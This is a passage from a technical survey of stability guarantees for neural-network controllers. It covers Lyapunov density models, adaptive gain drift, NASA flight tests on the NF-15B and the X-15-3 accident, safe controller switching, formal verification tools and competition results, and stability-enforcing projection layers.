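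The training data for the unstable plant $x^+ = 2x + u$ might be spread evenly over states between −1 and 1 and inputs between −0.5 and 0.5. The state 0.6 is well inside the data, but even if the controller applies the strongest opposing input in the data, −0.5, at every step, the state moves to 0.7, then 0.9, and then 1.3, which is outside the data. The controller can keep the system within the data forever only if the state starts between −0.5 and 0.5.

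Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, proposed a function that takes this future into account. For a state and an input, it gives the lowest density that the system will have to pass through if all later inputs are the best possible:

$$G(x_0,u_0) = \min_{u_1,u_2,\dots}\ \max_{t \ge 0}\ \bigl(-\log P(x_t,u_t)\bigr)$$

A large $G$ means that the system must eventually enter a region with little data. If $G \le -\log c$ at the start, some sequence of inputs keeps the density at $c$ or above forever. The proof resembles the one for Lyapunov functions, because from any state and input, some next input keeps $G$ from rising. But $G$ need not fall, so the system can stay near the data without converging to an equilibrium. In one example, the data form a ring and the system keeps circling inside it.

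Kang and colleagues compute $G$ by starting from $-\log P$ and repeatedly replacing each value with the larger of $-\log P(x,u)$ and the smallest $G$ available at the next state. They used $G$ to constrain a predictive controller for a hopping robot, a lunar lander and a simulated patient's glucose level. On all three tasks, the controller earned more reward with this constraint than with a plain density limit, a limit based on disagreement between several models, or no limit.

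Choosing the threshold $c$ requires a compromise. With a loose threshold the hopper fell over, and with a strict one it stayed near the data by standing still, so it did not accomplish the task. How engineers collect the data also matters. On an unstable linear plant, data from random inputs left only a tiny region in which the system could stay at high density, whereas data from a noisy stabilising controller preserved most of the original region.

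Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a network can be inaccurate even close to the data. They also learn $G$ from the same data, so it has errors too. Their main error bound uses a discount factor that weakens the guarantee over time. With a discount of 0.99 and no other error, a guaranteed density of 0.1 drops to about 0.002 after 100 steps. The guarantee also assumes that the plant does not change, since a different plant would move to different next states.

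A Lyapunov density model could not help an imitator on the challenging pair, because even the smallest error moves the state off the line that contains the nearby data, to a place where every input has zero density.

A controller could also stop when conditions become unfamiliar. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies controllers trained by imitation that can stop acting, and gives guarantees under arbitrary changes in the dynamics. It requires demonstrations from the original system and recorded trajectories from the changed system that omit the expert's actions. On an unstable plant, stopping is safe only if another controller can take over in time.

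## Controllers that change their gains in operation

A network that keeps training in operation can correct its gain when the plant changes or the loop reaches states missing from the training data. But the rule that updates the weights then becomes part of the feedback loop, because the weights determine how the plant moves and that motion determines the next update. The loop can become unstable even if the controller would stabilise the plant with fixed weights.

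### A gain that drifts

The delayed loop $x'(t) = -g\,x(t - 0.1) + w$ is stable for any constant feedback strength $g$ between zero and 15.7. Suppose instead that $g$ follows the rule $g' = x^2$, which strengthens the feedback whenever the state is away from zero. A constant disturbance $w = 1$ holds the state near $1/g$, so $g$ keeps rising. Starting from 1, it passes 15.7 after about 21 minutes. Until then the loop's performance improves steadily, with the state coming within 0.06 of zero, so there is no warning of instability. Then an oscillation begins to grow, and the larger values of $x^2$ raise $g$ faster.

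A common remedy adds a damping term that pulls the gain back:

$$g' = x^2 - L|x|g$$

The gain $g$ now settles at $\sqrt{w/L}$. With $w = 1$ and $L = 0.01$ it settles at 10, which is safe, but with $L = 0.001$ it rises towards 32 and the loop becomes unstable. Like a stability penalty, the damping term fails if its weight is too small. A weight that suits one disturbance may also be too small for a larger one. With $L = 0.01$, tripling the disturbance makes the gain settle at 17 instead of 10. A larger disturbance can therefore destabilise this loop, which cannot happen in a loop with a fixed linear gain.

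### Adaptation as an equilibrium

Galatolo and Lippi (2026) analyse the weights and the states together in *Autonomous Neural Adaptive Control as a Self-Consistent Transfer Operator*. They define an adaptive equilibrium as a set of weights and a distribution of states such that the controller with those weights maintains the distribution, and the loss gradient averaged over the distribution is zero. If the states settle quickly under any fixed controller near the equilibrium, and the averaged gradient pushes the weights back after a small change, the weights and the states both converge for every sufficiently small learning rate. But halving the learning rate doubles the time the weights need to converge.

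The simulations use the stiffening joint from Lippi's earlier work, confined to positions between −2 and 2. One of the weights is a constant offset, and each update multiplies its error by about $1 - \delta$, where $\delta$ is the learning rate. When $\delta$ exceeds 2, this factor is below −1, so the error changes sign and grows. For $\delta$ between 2 and about 2.19, the oscillation stays bounded and the joint remains near zero. Above that range, the oscillating weights weaken the controller's restoring effect until the joint becomes unstable and its states spread over the whole permitted range.

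Adaptation can also make an unstable loop stable again. In another simulation, Galatolo and Lippi trained the network alongside a strong conventional controller and then replaced that controller with a weaker one. The slope of the closed loop at zero became 1.26, so small deviations grew by 26% per step, and the joint moved to positions near ±1.42. When they resumed updating the network, the loop became stable around zero again.

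The instability helped here because it exposed the network to a wide range of states. The data contain little information near a well-regulated equilibrium, and with low noise the error in the slowest combination of weights took about 78,000 updates to shrink by a factor of 2.7. However, the joint could not leave its permitted range, so the network had unlimited time to recover. On a real machine, the state may diverge before the weights adapt. The simulations also averaged each update over many copies of the joint, whereas a real controller must learn from one noisy trajectory.

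### Neural networks on an F-15

In 2006, NASA began flying a modified F-15 with neural networks that learned in flight. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, describe a conventional controller with three small networks added to it, for pitch, roll and yaw. Each network returned a weighted sum of its inputs. Changing the weights was therefore equivalent to changing the conventional controller's gains, or to adding new feedback paths between the axes. The update rule was

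$$W' = -G\,(eB_a + L|e|W)$$

where $W$ is a weight, $B_a$ its input, $e$ the error signal and $G$ the learning rate. The second term is the same kind of damping as in the scalar example. The engineers also capped the weights and gave the learning inputs dead zones, so that errors too small to indicate a failure would not change the weights.

One test simulated damage by locking the left stabilator in place. The stabilators are movable tail surfaces that help control both pitch and roll, so with one stuck, a pitch command produced half the usual pitching moment and also rolled the aircraft. Two pilots flew in close formation and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, on which lower numbers are better. After some practice, they rated fine tracking without adaptation at 3 or 4.

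Adaptation generally improved the pitch response. But in two of the three stuck positions, one pilot experienced a pilot-induced oscillation in roll and gave a rating of 7. The other pilot experienced none in this task. In such an oscillation, the pilot's corrections sustain the motion they are meant to stop, so the aircraft and its controller can be stable on their own.

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found the cause by putting the recorded weights into a linear model of the aircraft. One pitch weight had grown to counter the unwanted coupling between roll and pitch, and it distorted the roll response. Moving a roll weight from −0.15 to its limit of −0.5 would have corrected the distortion, but the dead zone, which was meant to prevent needless adaptation, removed every error that could have changed that weight, even during the oscillation.

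Another test made the airframe itself less stable. The aircraft's canards, small wings ahead of the main wing, normally moved in response to its angle to the airflow, and engineers changed the strength and direction of that response. In *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, Bosworth reports two stability margins for the pitch loop. The phase margin is the additional lag, in degrees, that the loop can tolerate before becoming unstable. The gain margin, converted here from decibels, is the share of its gain that the loop can lose before becoming unstable.

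| Canard multiplier | Phase margin, no adaptation | Phase margin, adaptation | Tolerable loss of gain, no adaptation | Tolerable loss of gain, adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 47.3° | 47.1° | 46% | 52% |
| −1.00 | 41.3° | 47.3° | 30% | 53% |
| −1.25 | 27.6° | 41.3° | 25% | 41% |
| −1.50 | 17.4° | 46.3° | 18% | 44% |
| −1.75 | 12.4° | not flown | 7% | not flown |

Adaptation kept the margins roughly constant while those of the fixed controller fell sharply, but the weights did not clearly converge. When the pilot repeated a test manoeuvre at −1.50, the weights kept changing and the loop gain kept rising, which reduced the margin against too much gain at high frequencies. The update rule responded to tracking errors and did not measure the margins, so it would have reacted only once the aircraft began to oscillate. Bosworth calculated the margins in the table with the weights frozen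 at their average values, so these margins are approximate for a controller that was still changing.

*Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* (Burken, Hanson and colleagues) explains why the gain tended to rise. The pitch and roll networks each had an input that included the conventional controller's output, which came from the same error that drove the learning. The input and the error therefore usually had the same sign, so the weight on that input grew in one direction. Delays of 0.05 to 0.06 seconds caused tracking errors that no weight could remove, so the weight kept growing until the loop oscillated. The oscillation then made the weight grow faster. The scalar example fails in the same way.

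The redesign removed that input, gave each axis a single dead zone, slowed learning during large commands, made the weights decay over time and changed how the yaw network measured its error. With the stabilator stuck, the average rating for fine tracking was 4 without adaptation, 5 with the original networks and 3 with the redesigned ones. The largest roll-rate error in one manoeuvre fell from about 14 to 7 degrees per second. The average ratings come from few flights, and because the engineers made all five changes together, the ratings do not show which changes mattered.

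Burken and colleagues report a Lyapunov proof that the tracking error and weights of this type of controller stay bounded. This guarantee is weak for a pilot, because a bounded error can still oscillate indefinitely.

These networks learned in flight from tracking errors rather than offline with a stability penalty, so NASA's tests don't measure how often penalty-trained controllers fail. The tests do show that, on a real aircraft, the same update rule can restore lost margins after one failure and cause an oscillation after another.

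### The X-15-3 accident

The X-15-3 rocket plane had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, which automatically adjusted the gains for its control surfaces. On 15 November 1967 the aircraft broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams.

*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) reconstructs the accident. One minute after launch, arcing in the motor of an onboard experiment began to disturb the electrical system. The pilot had no reliable control during the disturbance, and the aircraft later entered a spin. It recovered from the spin into an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the control system entered a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation that drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that.

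Engineers disagree about the role of adaptation. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, trace the instability to the interaction between the adaptive controller and the aircraft's dynamics. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, they had reproduced the abnormal behaviour in a simulation with a detailed model of the MH-96. A later analysis of the flight's divergent limit cycle concludes that adaptation was not a causal factor and attributes the limit cycle to a design error in the structural filters, which are meant to keep airframe vibrations out of the feedback signal.

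According to Barshi and colleagues, the electrical fault started the accident and the loads from the limit cycle broke up the aircraft. The contributing factors they list include the MH-96's known tendency to oscillate near its maximum gain, the design of the pilot's display, and mistakes made under a very high workload. They think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted the mission when the first malfunctions appeared.

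The accident is therefore weak evidence that changing gains in operation is dangerous in itself, because the system might also have oscillated with a fixed gain of the same size and the same filters. It is even weaker evidence about stability penalties, because the MH-96 was not a neural network and had no training loss.

### Switching between stabilising controllers

Updates can cause instability even if every version of the controller would stabilise the plant on its own. For example, a plant with two states and two inputs might have two controllers. Under the first, the state $(x_1, x_2)$ becomes $(2x_2, 0)$ in one step. Under the second, it becomes $(0, 2x_1)$. Either controller alone brings any state to zero in two steps. But if they alternate, starting with the first, the state $(0, 1)$ becomes $(2, 0)$, then $(0, 4)$, then $(8, 0)$, and keeps doubling in size at every step.

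Each controller lets the deviation grow for one step before removing it, and the switch always comes just after the growth. Using each controller for at least two steps would prevent the problem. A single Lyapunov function that decreases under both controllers would also prevent it, because no order of switching could make the function increase, but no such function exists for this pair.

Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate (2026), in *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps*, allow a new controller to take over only when the state is small enough. Their controllers come from a family related to the Youla parametrisation, whose members keep a stable plant stable for any weights. Let $\gamma_F$ and $\gamma_M$ limit how much the plant and the new controller can amplify the signals they receive. Update number $i$ may take place at a state $x$ if

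$$\gamma_F(\gamma_M + 1)\,|x| \le r_i$$

where the designer chooses the budgets $r_i$ so that the sum of their squares is finite. Each update can then add only a limited amount to the total deviation, and even infinitely many updates add a finite amount. With $\gamma_F = 2$, $\gamma_M = 4$ and $r_i = 1$, the state must be within 0.1 of zero. A gentler controller with $\gamma_M = 1$ could take over at 0.25.

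The designer can attempt updates at fixed times, calculating the largest permitted $\gamma_M$ from the current state and keeping the old controller if no value qualifies. Alternatively, the designer can fix $\gamma_M$ and wait to update until the state is small enough. The new controller does not have to be optimal, so training can stop early without affecting the guarantee. In a simulation of two robots passing through a narrow gap, updates every two steps reduced the average cost by 35% compared with a controller trained once offline, and by 40% when the robots received sudden pushes. These performance figures do not measure how often updates made without the rule would have caused instability.

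The guarantee requires a valid bound $\gamma_F$ and a plant that is stable, either on its own or because another controller has stabilised it. It also requires an accurate model, because the controller uses the model to calculate the disturbance. Saccani and colleagues leave the case of an inaccurate model to future work. This version of the rule also assumes that the disturbance has finite total energy. If the disturbance never dies out, the budgets may shrink until the state is never small enough for another update. Constant budgets avoid this, but then the theorem guarantees only that the state stays bounded.

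*Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (Cao and Borrelli, 2025) restricts the change in the weights instead. The method starts with a simple controller known to be safe and adds a network whose output is initially zero. Before each update, it measures a safety score for several nearby settings of the weights. It then uses a bound on how fast the score can change to find a set of weight changes that should keep the controller safe, and applies the one closest to the ordinary training step. Making no change is always an option, so a safe controller should stay safe through any number of updates.

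For a linear plant, the score tests whether the remaining cost under the original safe controller falls by enough at every step. If this condition holds throughout a region, that cost is a Lyapunov function for every version of the controller, and switching between versions is safe at any time within that region.

Cao and Borrelli tested the method on a simulated mass moving along a line, with the network imitating a deliberately harmful expert. The learned controller moved closer to the expert's behaviour but still stabilised the mass from every state where the original controller did, while the expert failed from some of those states. In a separate curve-fitting task with a limit on the output, the projection kept the network within the limit, but a soft penalty with a weight of 1, the only weight they tried, did not.

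In practice the guarantee is weaker than the one in the theorem. Cao and Borrelli estimate the bound on the score's rate of change from observed values, so the estimate can be too low, and they raise it only after a violation. They also check the safety condition only on a grid of 50 by 50 states. Positions and velocities range from −15 to 15, so neighbouring grid points are about 0.6 apart, and an update that passes at every point can still violate the condition between them.

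## Proving stability after training

A verifier computes an upper bound on the change in the Lyapunov function $V$ that holds for every state in a box. If the bound is negative, $V$ falls at every state in the box, including unsampled ones. Because the verifier runs after training, the proof does not depend on how the training states were distributed.

### Training, searching and verifying

Most methods alternate between training and checking, which is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. In a typical version, Ledesma Martin and Pauli train the controller and $V$ on the Lyapunov risk, the hinge penalty described earlier. Every ten epochs, the program draws new states from a region larger than the one it has to certify. It then searches for violations by projected gradient descent, moving each state in the direction that increases the violation fastest and pulling back any state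 that leaves the region. The program adds every violating state it finds to the training data.

The search can miss violations, so after 500 epochs the program passes both networks to a verifier. If verification fails, the program adds the states that the verifier returns to a permanent set used in all later training, then trains for another 500 epochs. The loop ends when verification succeeds or after 15 minutes. On the inverted pendulum, the program needed an average of 5.4 attempts with an ordinary network for $V$, but only one in each of five runs with a quadratic $V$.

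*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment et al., 2026) uses a similar loop to find $V$ for a controller that is already trained. Its verifier looks for a violation in every part of the region instead of stopping at the first one. For an early candidate on the Lorenz system, a simple three-state model of convection, it found one violation within 2.4 seconds and 221 within 12 seconds, so the next round of training has many more violations to correct.

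Late in training, the remaining violations can be hard to find. For one candidate on a two-joint robot arm, only one part of the region still contained a violation. Hyperlyve found it in 13 seconds, while α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier, took 53 minutes. Random samples would probably have missed it, and the training penalty would have been close to zero.

### Bounds on one small layer

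A small example shows how a verifier bounds a network's output. Suppose the change in $V$ over one step is $y = z_1 - z_2$, with

$$z_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2), \qquad z_2 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 + 1)$$

and both states lie between 0 and 1. The simplest method is interval bound propagation. If the inputs of a layer $Wx + b$ fill a box with centre $c$ and half-widths $r$, the outputs lie in a box with centre $Wc + b$ and half-widths $|W|r$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. Here every entry of $c$ and $r$ is 0.5, so the two ReLU inputs have centres 0 and 2 and half-widths of 1. The first lies between −1 and 1, and the second between 1 and 3.

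So $z_1$ is at most 1 and $z_2$ is at least 1, which means $y$ is at most 0. This bound isn't enough to prove that $V$ falls. The true maximum of $y$ is −1, but interval arithmetic gives a looser bound because it treats $z_1$ and $z_2$ as independent, even though $z_1$ reaches 1 only at the state $(1, 0)$ and $z_2$ drops to 1 only at $(0, 0)$.

Splitting the box in half at $x_1 = 0.5$ lowers the bound to −0.5 in both halves, which completes the proof. Splitting it at $x_2 = 0.5$ instead leaves the bound for the lower half at 0, so the proof remains incomplete.

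Linear bound propagation avoids the split by keeping track of how each output depends on the state. Between −1 and 1, the ReLU function never rises above the straight line that joins its two end points, so $z_1 \le (x_1 - x_2 + 1)/2$. Subtracting $z_2$ gives

$$y \le -0.5 - 0.5x_1 - 1.5x_2$$

which is at most −0.5 over the whole box.

A mixed-integer program describes the ReLU exactly, with a variable $a$ that can only be 0 or 1:

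$$x_1 - x_2 = z_1 - s, \qquad 0 \le z_1 \le a, \qquad 0 \le s \le 1 - a$$

Setting $a = 1$ forces $s$ to zero, so the unit passes its input through, while setting $a = 0$ forces $z_1$ to zero. The second ReLU needs no such variable, because its input is positive everywhere in the box. A solver that checks both values of $a$ returns the true maximum, −1.

### What each verifier returns

Logic solvers such as dReal search the region for a state that violates the condition. If the solver shows that no such state exists, the condition holds throughout the region. But dReal allows a small numerical tolerance, so a state it returns may violate only a slightly stricter version of the condition. dReal handles sines and other smooth functions directly, which is convenient for mechanical plants.

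A mixed-integer program computes the largest change in $V$ over a cell of the region. Ledesma Martin and Pauli encode both networks exactly but replace the plant's nonlinear equations with linear upper and lower bounds. A negative result therefore proves that $V$ decreases throughout the cell, while a positive result may be due to loose bounds. If $k$ ReLUs can switch on or off within the cell, the solver may have to consider up to $2^k$ combinations. Smaller cells reduce this number because fewer ReLUs can switch within them.

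α,β-CROWN combines linear bound propagation with branch-and-bound. It computes a bound for each box, discards the boxes where the proof succeeds, splits the others and repeats, handling many boxes in parallel on a graphics processor. It also searches for violating states. The outcome is a proof, a violating state, or no answer if time runs out.

Hyperlyve uses the fact that the ReLUs in a network divide the state space into flat-sided regions, with $V$ affine within each one. The verifier can therefore show that $V$ is positive by checking only the corners of every region. The gradient of $V$ is constant within a region, so the rate of change $V' = \nabla V \cdot f(x)$ is a fixed combination of the closed-loop equations $f$, and the verifier has to bound only those equations.

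Yarbrough and colleagues prove that deciding whether a ReLU network is positive everywhere except at the equilibrium is co-NP-complete, so neither these methods nor any others can do it in polynomial time for every network unless P equals NP.

### From a verified box to a region of attraction

Even if $V$ falls throughout a box, the box may not be a region of attraction, because a trajectory can leave it while $V$ is falling. In the earlier switching example, the first controller moves the state $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(2x_2, 0)$. The function $V = x_1^2 + 4.2x_2^2$ falls at every nonzero state, but suppose a verifier has checked this only in the box where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1. The state $(0, 1)$ moves to $(2, 0)$, which is outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

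Ledesma Martin and Pauli's rule for choosing the level $c$ in $V < c$, described earlier, prevents this. In this example, the points outside the box that the loop can reach in one step have $x_2 = 0$ and $|x_1|$ between 1 and 2, so $V > 1$ at all of them. The certified region is the ellipse $V < 1$, which fills 38% of the box.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, instead include the exit test in the condition itself. At every state in the box with $V(x) < \rho$, they require that

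$$V(x^+) \le (1 - \kappa)V(x) \quad \text{and} \quad x^+ \text{ is in the box}$$

with $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. The function then has to fall only inside the certified region, and not in the corners of the box.

Yarbrough and colleagues omit this step. They treat the whole box in which $V$ falls as certified and describe it as larger than the regions of attraction that other tools find. That comparison is misleading because trajectories can leave the box. One of their test plants is $x_1' = -x_1 + x_1x_2$, $x_2' = -x_2$, on a box that extends to 10 in each direction. From $(10, 10)$, $x_1$ climbs to about 8,100 before it returns to zero. Earlier work showed that this plant is stable from every starting state, but a Lyapunov function valid only inside the box does not prove it.

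Verifiers also usually leave out a small ball around the equilibrium where the decrease is too small to confirm, and the size of this ball depends on the shape of $V$. For the earlier loop $x^+ = 0.9x$ with $V = x^2$, bounds with an error of one millionth cannot confirm the decrease at points within 0.0023 of the equilibrium. With $V = |x|$, the change is $-0.1|x|$, and that distance shrinks to 0.00001.

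Hyperlyve's functions have the second shape near the equilibrium, which helps explain why it leaves out a ball of radius only $10^{-6}$. According to Yarbrough and colleagues, the radius is about $10^{-4}$ for FOSSIL and $10^{-2}$ for LyZNet, two tools based on dReal, and about 0.1 on a rescaled measure for a recent method based on α,β-CROWN. The eigenvalue test can show that deviations inside the ball die out, but it completes the proof only if the linear approximation is accurate enough throughout the ball.

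### Training on boxes instead of samples

Removing counterexamples one at a time can produce a network that satisfies the condition but is very slow to verify, because the training reduces the violation at individual states without tightening the bounds that a verifier later computes.

Shi and colleagues therefore train on the bounds themselves. Their training data are boxes that cover the region, and the loss applies a hinge to the certified upper bound for each box. A hinge loss of zero proves that the condition holds throughout the box. After each epoch, the program halves every unproven box along whichever direction lowers the loss most. Another term in the loss rewards a large certified region, because training could otherwise meet the condition by shrinking the region to almost nothing.

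For a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, the number of boxes grew from 46,336 to 29 million in 1.5 hours of training. By the end, 95.6% of them needed no further splitting. Starting the final verification from these boxes reduced its time from 144 to 49 seconds.

The table compares the results with those of the best earlier method for each plant. These earlier methods all trained on individual counterexamples. The table gives the certified region as a share of the box under study, calculated from the sizes that Shi and colleagues report. In the last row, the controller receives only some measurements, and the estimation errors count as extra states.

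| Plant | States | Certified share | Earlier share | Verification time | Earlier time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 79% | 33% | 2.2 s | 25 s |
| Path-following vehicle, tight steering limit | 2 | 39% | 29% | 3.6 s | 34 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 8.4% | 0.2% | 2.7 s | 2.2 min |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 1.0% | 0.06% | 49 s | 1.1 h |
| Quadrotor, partial measurements | 8 | 0.1% | 0.0007% | 0.8 h | 8.9 h |

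The small shares in the last two rows partly reflect geometry, since the largest ellipsoid that fits inside a six-dimensional box fills only 8% of it. The improvements also look larger by volume than by distance. In the last row, the new region has 164 times the volume of the old one but is on average only about 1.9 times as wide in each direction.

### The choice of Lyapunov function

Ledesma Martin and Pauli compared several forms of $V$, including a network called a PLNet, which they define as

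$$V(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|G(x) - G(0)\|^2$$

The network $G$ stretches distances by a factor between two fixed limits, $\mu$ and $\nu$. This makes $V$ positive for any weights and keeps the sets $V < c$ from becoming very long and thin. After verifying the original box, the program checked successive rings around it, without retraining, until a check failed. The table gives the average certified area over five runs, before and after this expansion, and the average total time.

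| Form of $V$ | Pendulum area | Time | Path-following area | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLNet | 132, then 821 | 259 s | 13.6, then 24.2 | 156 s |
| Quadratic | 60, then 324 | 159 s | 12.1, then 55.8 | 73 s |
| Ordinary network | 40, then 194 | 243 s | 9.8, then 16.0 | 135 s |

The PLNet did best on the pendulum, but on the path-following vehicle a simple quadratic function took half the time and gave more than twice the PLNet's area after the expansion. Tightening the limits on $G$ by reducing the ratio of $\nu$ to $\mu$ from 4 to 2 raised the expanded area from 558 to 1,511 on the pendulum and from 19.5 to 27.1 on the vehicle, although each figure comes from a single run.

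Shi and colleagues certified a region with an area of 505 on what appears to be the same pendulum, with the same box and torque limit. That is almost four times the PLNet's area before expansion. Training on boxes may account for much of the difference. Shi and colleagues' exit test also lets the certified region extend to the edges of the box, while the rule that Ledesma Martin and Pauli use keeps it further inside.

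### Higher dimensions and the verification competitions

Yarbrough and colleagues tested Hyperlyve on plants with up to ten states, limiting each run to one hour. The times below include training $V$ but not training the controller.

| Plant | States | Neural controller | Hyperlyve | Fastest other tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | yes | 11 s | 318 s |
| Lorenz system | 3 | no | 43 s | 251 s |
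| Two-joint arm | 4 | yes | 53 min | none succeeded |
| Epidemic model | 5 | no | 10 s | 112 s |
| Epidemic model | 10 | no | 77 s | none succeeded |

The ten-state result has limited relevance to learned control, because the epidemic model has no controller and its $V$ has only 24 ReLUs. The largest plant with a neural controller has four states, and its box covers only joint angles within 22.5 degrees of the equilibrium. The tools also trained different kinds of networks and certified different regions, so their times are only roughly comparable.

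An annual competition for verification tools offers a more even comparison, since every tool is tested on the same networks with hardware of equal cost. One of its benchmarks has 80 Lyapunov problems for a six-state quadrotor controller trained with Shi and colleagues' method. The task in each problem is to determine whether the condition holds in a ring $c_1 < V(x) < c_2$. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list only α,β-CROWN as solving any of them. It solved all 80, proving that the condition holds in 68 and finding counterexamples in the other 12.

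According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Vibecheck also solved all 80 problems a year later. Two researchers had built it in two months with an AI coding tool. The time limit averaged 27 seconds per problem. No other tool verified any of the rings, though two found some of the counterexamples. Verification at this scale is therefore fast, but it depends heavily on which tool is used.

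### Controllers from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a controller to keep its total future cost low. The value function $J$ gives this total from each state, usually with later costs discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. Discounting can keep $J$ finite even when the loop is unstable, so $J$ is not always a Lyapunov function, although it seems a natural candidate. For example, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a cost of $x^2$ per step, the unstable loop $x^+ = 1.004x$ has a value of about $484x^2$.

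The value function can also rise along the trajectories of a stable loop. If $\ell(x)$ is the cost of the current step, then $J(x) = \ell(x) + \gamma J(x^+)$, so $J$ falls only where

$$\ell(x) > (1 - \gamma)J(x)$$

Suppose the loop $(x_1, x_2) \to (2x_2, 0)$ has a cost of $x_1^2$ per step. At the state $(0, 1)$, the current cost is zero and $J$ is 3.96. $J$ rises to 4 after one step and falls to zero after two.

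A generalised Lyapunov function allows such a temporary rise. It has to fall only on average over several steps, for example

$$\tfrac{1}{2}V(x_{t+1}) + \tfrac{1}{2}V(x_{t+2}) < V(x_t)$$

The value function in the example meets this condition because the average of 4 and 0 is below 3.96. The penalty that Xie and colleagues used for their chemical reactor has a similar two-step form.

If $V$ satisfies this condition, then $V(x_t) + \tfrac{1}{2}V(x_{t+1})$ falls at every step and is an ordinary Lyapunov function. Relaxing the condition therefore does not make more loops provably stable, but it may make a suitable function easier to find. Verification becomes harder because the verifier has to follow the plant and controller through two steps, which loosens the bounds, and confirm that the state stays in the region after each step.

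### Limits

The computation needed for verification rises steeply with the number of states. Halving a box in every dimension produces 64 smaller boxes for a system with six states and 4,096 for one with twelve. Shi and colleagues examined about 154 million boxes in the final verification of the quadrotor with six states and 2.7 billion for the version with eight. They note that their method, like earlier ones, has only handled plants with few states, and that verification may become impossible when there are too many.

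A failed verification does not show that the loop is unstable, because the bounds may have been too loose or the time limit too short. Even a genuine counterexample rules out only that $V$. For the stable loop $(x_1, x_2) \to (2x_2, 0)$, the function $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ rises from 1 to 4 in one step from the state $(0, 1)$, but $x_1^2 + 4.2x_2^2$ proves stability.

A reported proof can also be wrong. Checking a neural $V$ requires a long computation by complicated software, unlike checking the matrix certificate of a linear loop. Ladner and colleagues recorded at least one incorrect result, or a claimed violation without a valid example, for eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition. α,β-CROWN had one such result and Vibecheck had none. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

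The proof applies only to the plant model given to the verifier. In the competition benchmark, that model is a small ReLU network trained to approximate the quadrotor's equations. Ledesma Martin and Pauli verify a pendulum model that approximates the motion in steps of 0.05 seconds. Inside the certified region, a shift in the states that the loop visits can no longer make the model unstable, but a change in mass or an outside force still can, because the verified condition includes neither. One could verify a range of masses at once by treating mass as an extra input, but this would add a dimension to the verification problem.

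## Output layers that force the stability condition to hold

A projection layer at the end of a network moves each output to a nearby point that satisfies the stability condition. The layer computes this condition from the plant's equations, so the stability guarantee doesn't depend on the training data. If the equations are right and some output satisfies the condition, unfamiliar states or plants may make the controller perform badly, but they can't make the loop unstable.

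### Correcting the input at each state

Donti and colleagues start from a Lyapunov function $V = x^{\mathsf T}Px$, which they find together with a linear gain $K$ by solving a matrix inequality. At each state, they compute the set of inputs that make $V$ fall fast enough. For the plant $x' = Ax + Bu$, the requirement $V' \le -\alpha V$ becomes

$$\eta^{\mathsf T}u \le \zeta, \qquad \eta = 2B^{\mathsf T}Px, \qquad \zeta = -x^{\mathsf T}(2PA + \alpha P)x$$

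At a given state, $\eta$ and $\zeta$ are fixed, so this is a linear condition on $u$. The layer leaves the network's output $\hat u$ alone if it satisfies the condition, and otherwise moves it straight to the boundary:

$$u = \hat u - \max\left(0,\ \frac{\eta^{\mathsf T}\hat u - \zeta}{\eta^{\mathsf T}\eta}\right)\eta$$

The whole correction takes one ReLU.

For the plant $x' = x + u$ with $V = x^2$, the derivative is $V' = 2x^2 + 2xu$. A required decay rate of 1 means $V' \le -V$, so the condition is $2xu \le -3x^2$. At $x = 1$ the input must be at most −1.5. If the network returns $\hat u = -0.5$, then $\eta = 2$, $\zeta = -3$ and $\eta\hat u - \zeta = 2$. Dividing by $\eta^2 = 4$ and multiplying by $\eta$ gives a correction of 1, which the layer subtracts from −0.5 to output −1.5. If the network returned −2, the condition would already hold and the layer would leave the input unchanged.

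A disturbance tightens the condition, because $V$ has to fall even in the worst case. With $x' = x + u + w$ and $|w| \le 0.5|x|$, the input at $x = 1$ must be at most −2. If the disturbance limit depends on the input instead, as in $|w| \le 0.5|u|$, the input must be at most −3. With several inputs, this second kind of limit gives the permitted set a curved boundary, and there is generally no formula for the nearest point. In that case Donti and colleagues use an iterative solver, which accounts for most of the extra running time reported earlier.

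The permitted set is never empty in this design, because it contains the linear input $Kx$ at every state. The layer moves $\hat u$ to the nearest permitted input, so the correction is never larger than the distance from $\hat u$ to $Kx$.

The guarantee can be local for nonlinear plants. For the cart-pole and the quadrotor, Donti and colleagues treat the error of a linear model as a disturbance, and their bound on that error holds only in a box around the equilibrium. They therefore start every run in a smaller box, chosen so that some set $V < c$ contains it and lies inside the larger box. Since $V$ decreases, the state stays in that set, where the bound holds.

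The layer also changes the outputs of some controllers that already stabilise the plant. In the example, the input $u = -1.2x$ is stabilising, but $V$ decays at a rate of only 0.4, so the layer changes the input to $-1.5x$.

### Projecting a gain and its certificate together

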